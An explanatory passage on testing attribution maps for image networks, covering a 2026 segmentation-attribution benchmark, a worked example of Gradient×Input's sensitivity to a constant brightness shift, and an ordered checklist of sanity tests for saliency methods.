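A more accurate map can be less stable. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on networks that assign a class to every pixel. Hiding regions one at a time gave the map with the best deletion results, but that map was the least stable under slight noise, blur, flips and changes in brightness or contrast. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gave the most stable map, and averaging the gradients first gave the best insertion results. The deletion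 result is partly due to the test's similarity to the winning method, since both hide regions. An unstable map can also be correct if the network itself uses different evidence in the altered image, so it helps to repeat a few removals on that image before concluding that the map is wrong.

A constant shift isolates a fault of the map. Add 1 to every pixel of the small image. The filter's weights add up to zero, so every feature-map value stays the same and the logit is still 7. The derivatives do not change either, but Gradient×Input multiplies them by new pixel values:

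| | Brightest pixel | Dimmer pixel | Black pixel left of the brightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Every pixel raised by 1 | 12 | 4 | −3 |

In other networks, changing the first layer's biases can cancel the shift, so that two networks given differently scaled files compute exactly the same outputs. Their Gradient×Input maps will still differ. Measuring each pixel from a baseline solves the problem if the baseline shifts with the image.

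### An order of tests

The cheapest tests come first, because a map that fails them does not need the others.

1. Run the class check, then the weight-randomisation check on the last layer. Reject the method if the maps hardly change.
2. Add noise at the level of the camera to ten copies of the image and compare the maps. Ignore details that come and go while the output stays the same.
3. Build a few two-by-two grids from images that the network classifies confidently. If the map often picks the wrong quarter, hide that quarter to see whether the network really uses it.
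4. Choose the number of regions and the required drop in advance. Hide the highest-scored regions, then equally large random ones, using both blur and a plain colour. The map has to beat the random regions with both.
5. For a method that will explain many images, remove each of 16 patches in turn on about a hundred of them and correlate the drops with the scores. This takes 1,600 runs plus one for each original image.
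6. Show the map to an expert last. Where the two disagree, hide the expert's region and the map's region separately and see which one moves the output.
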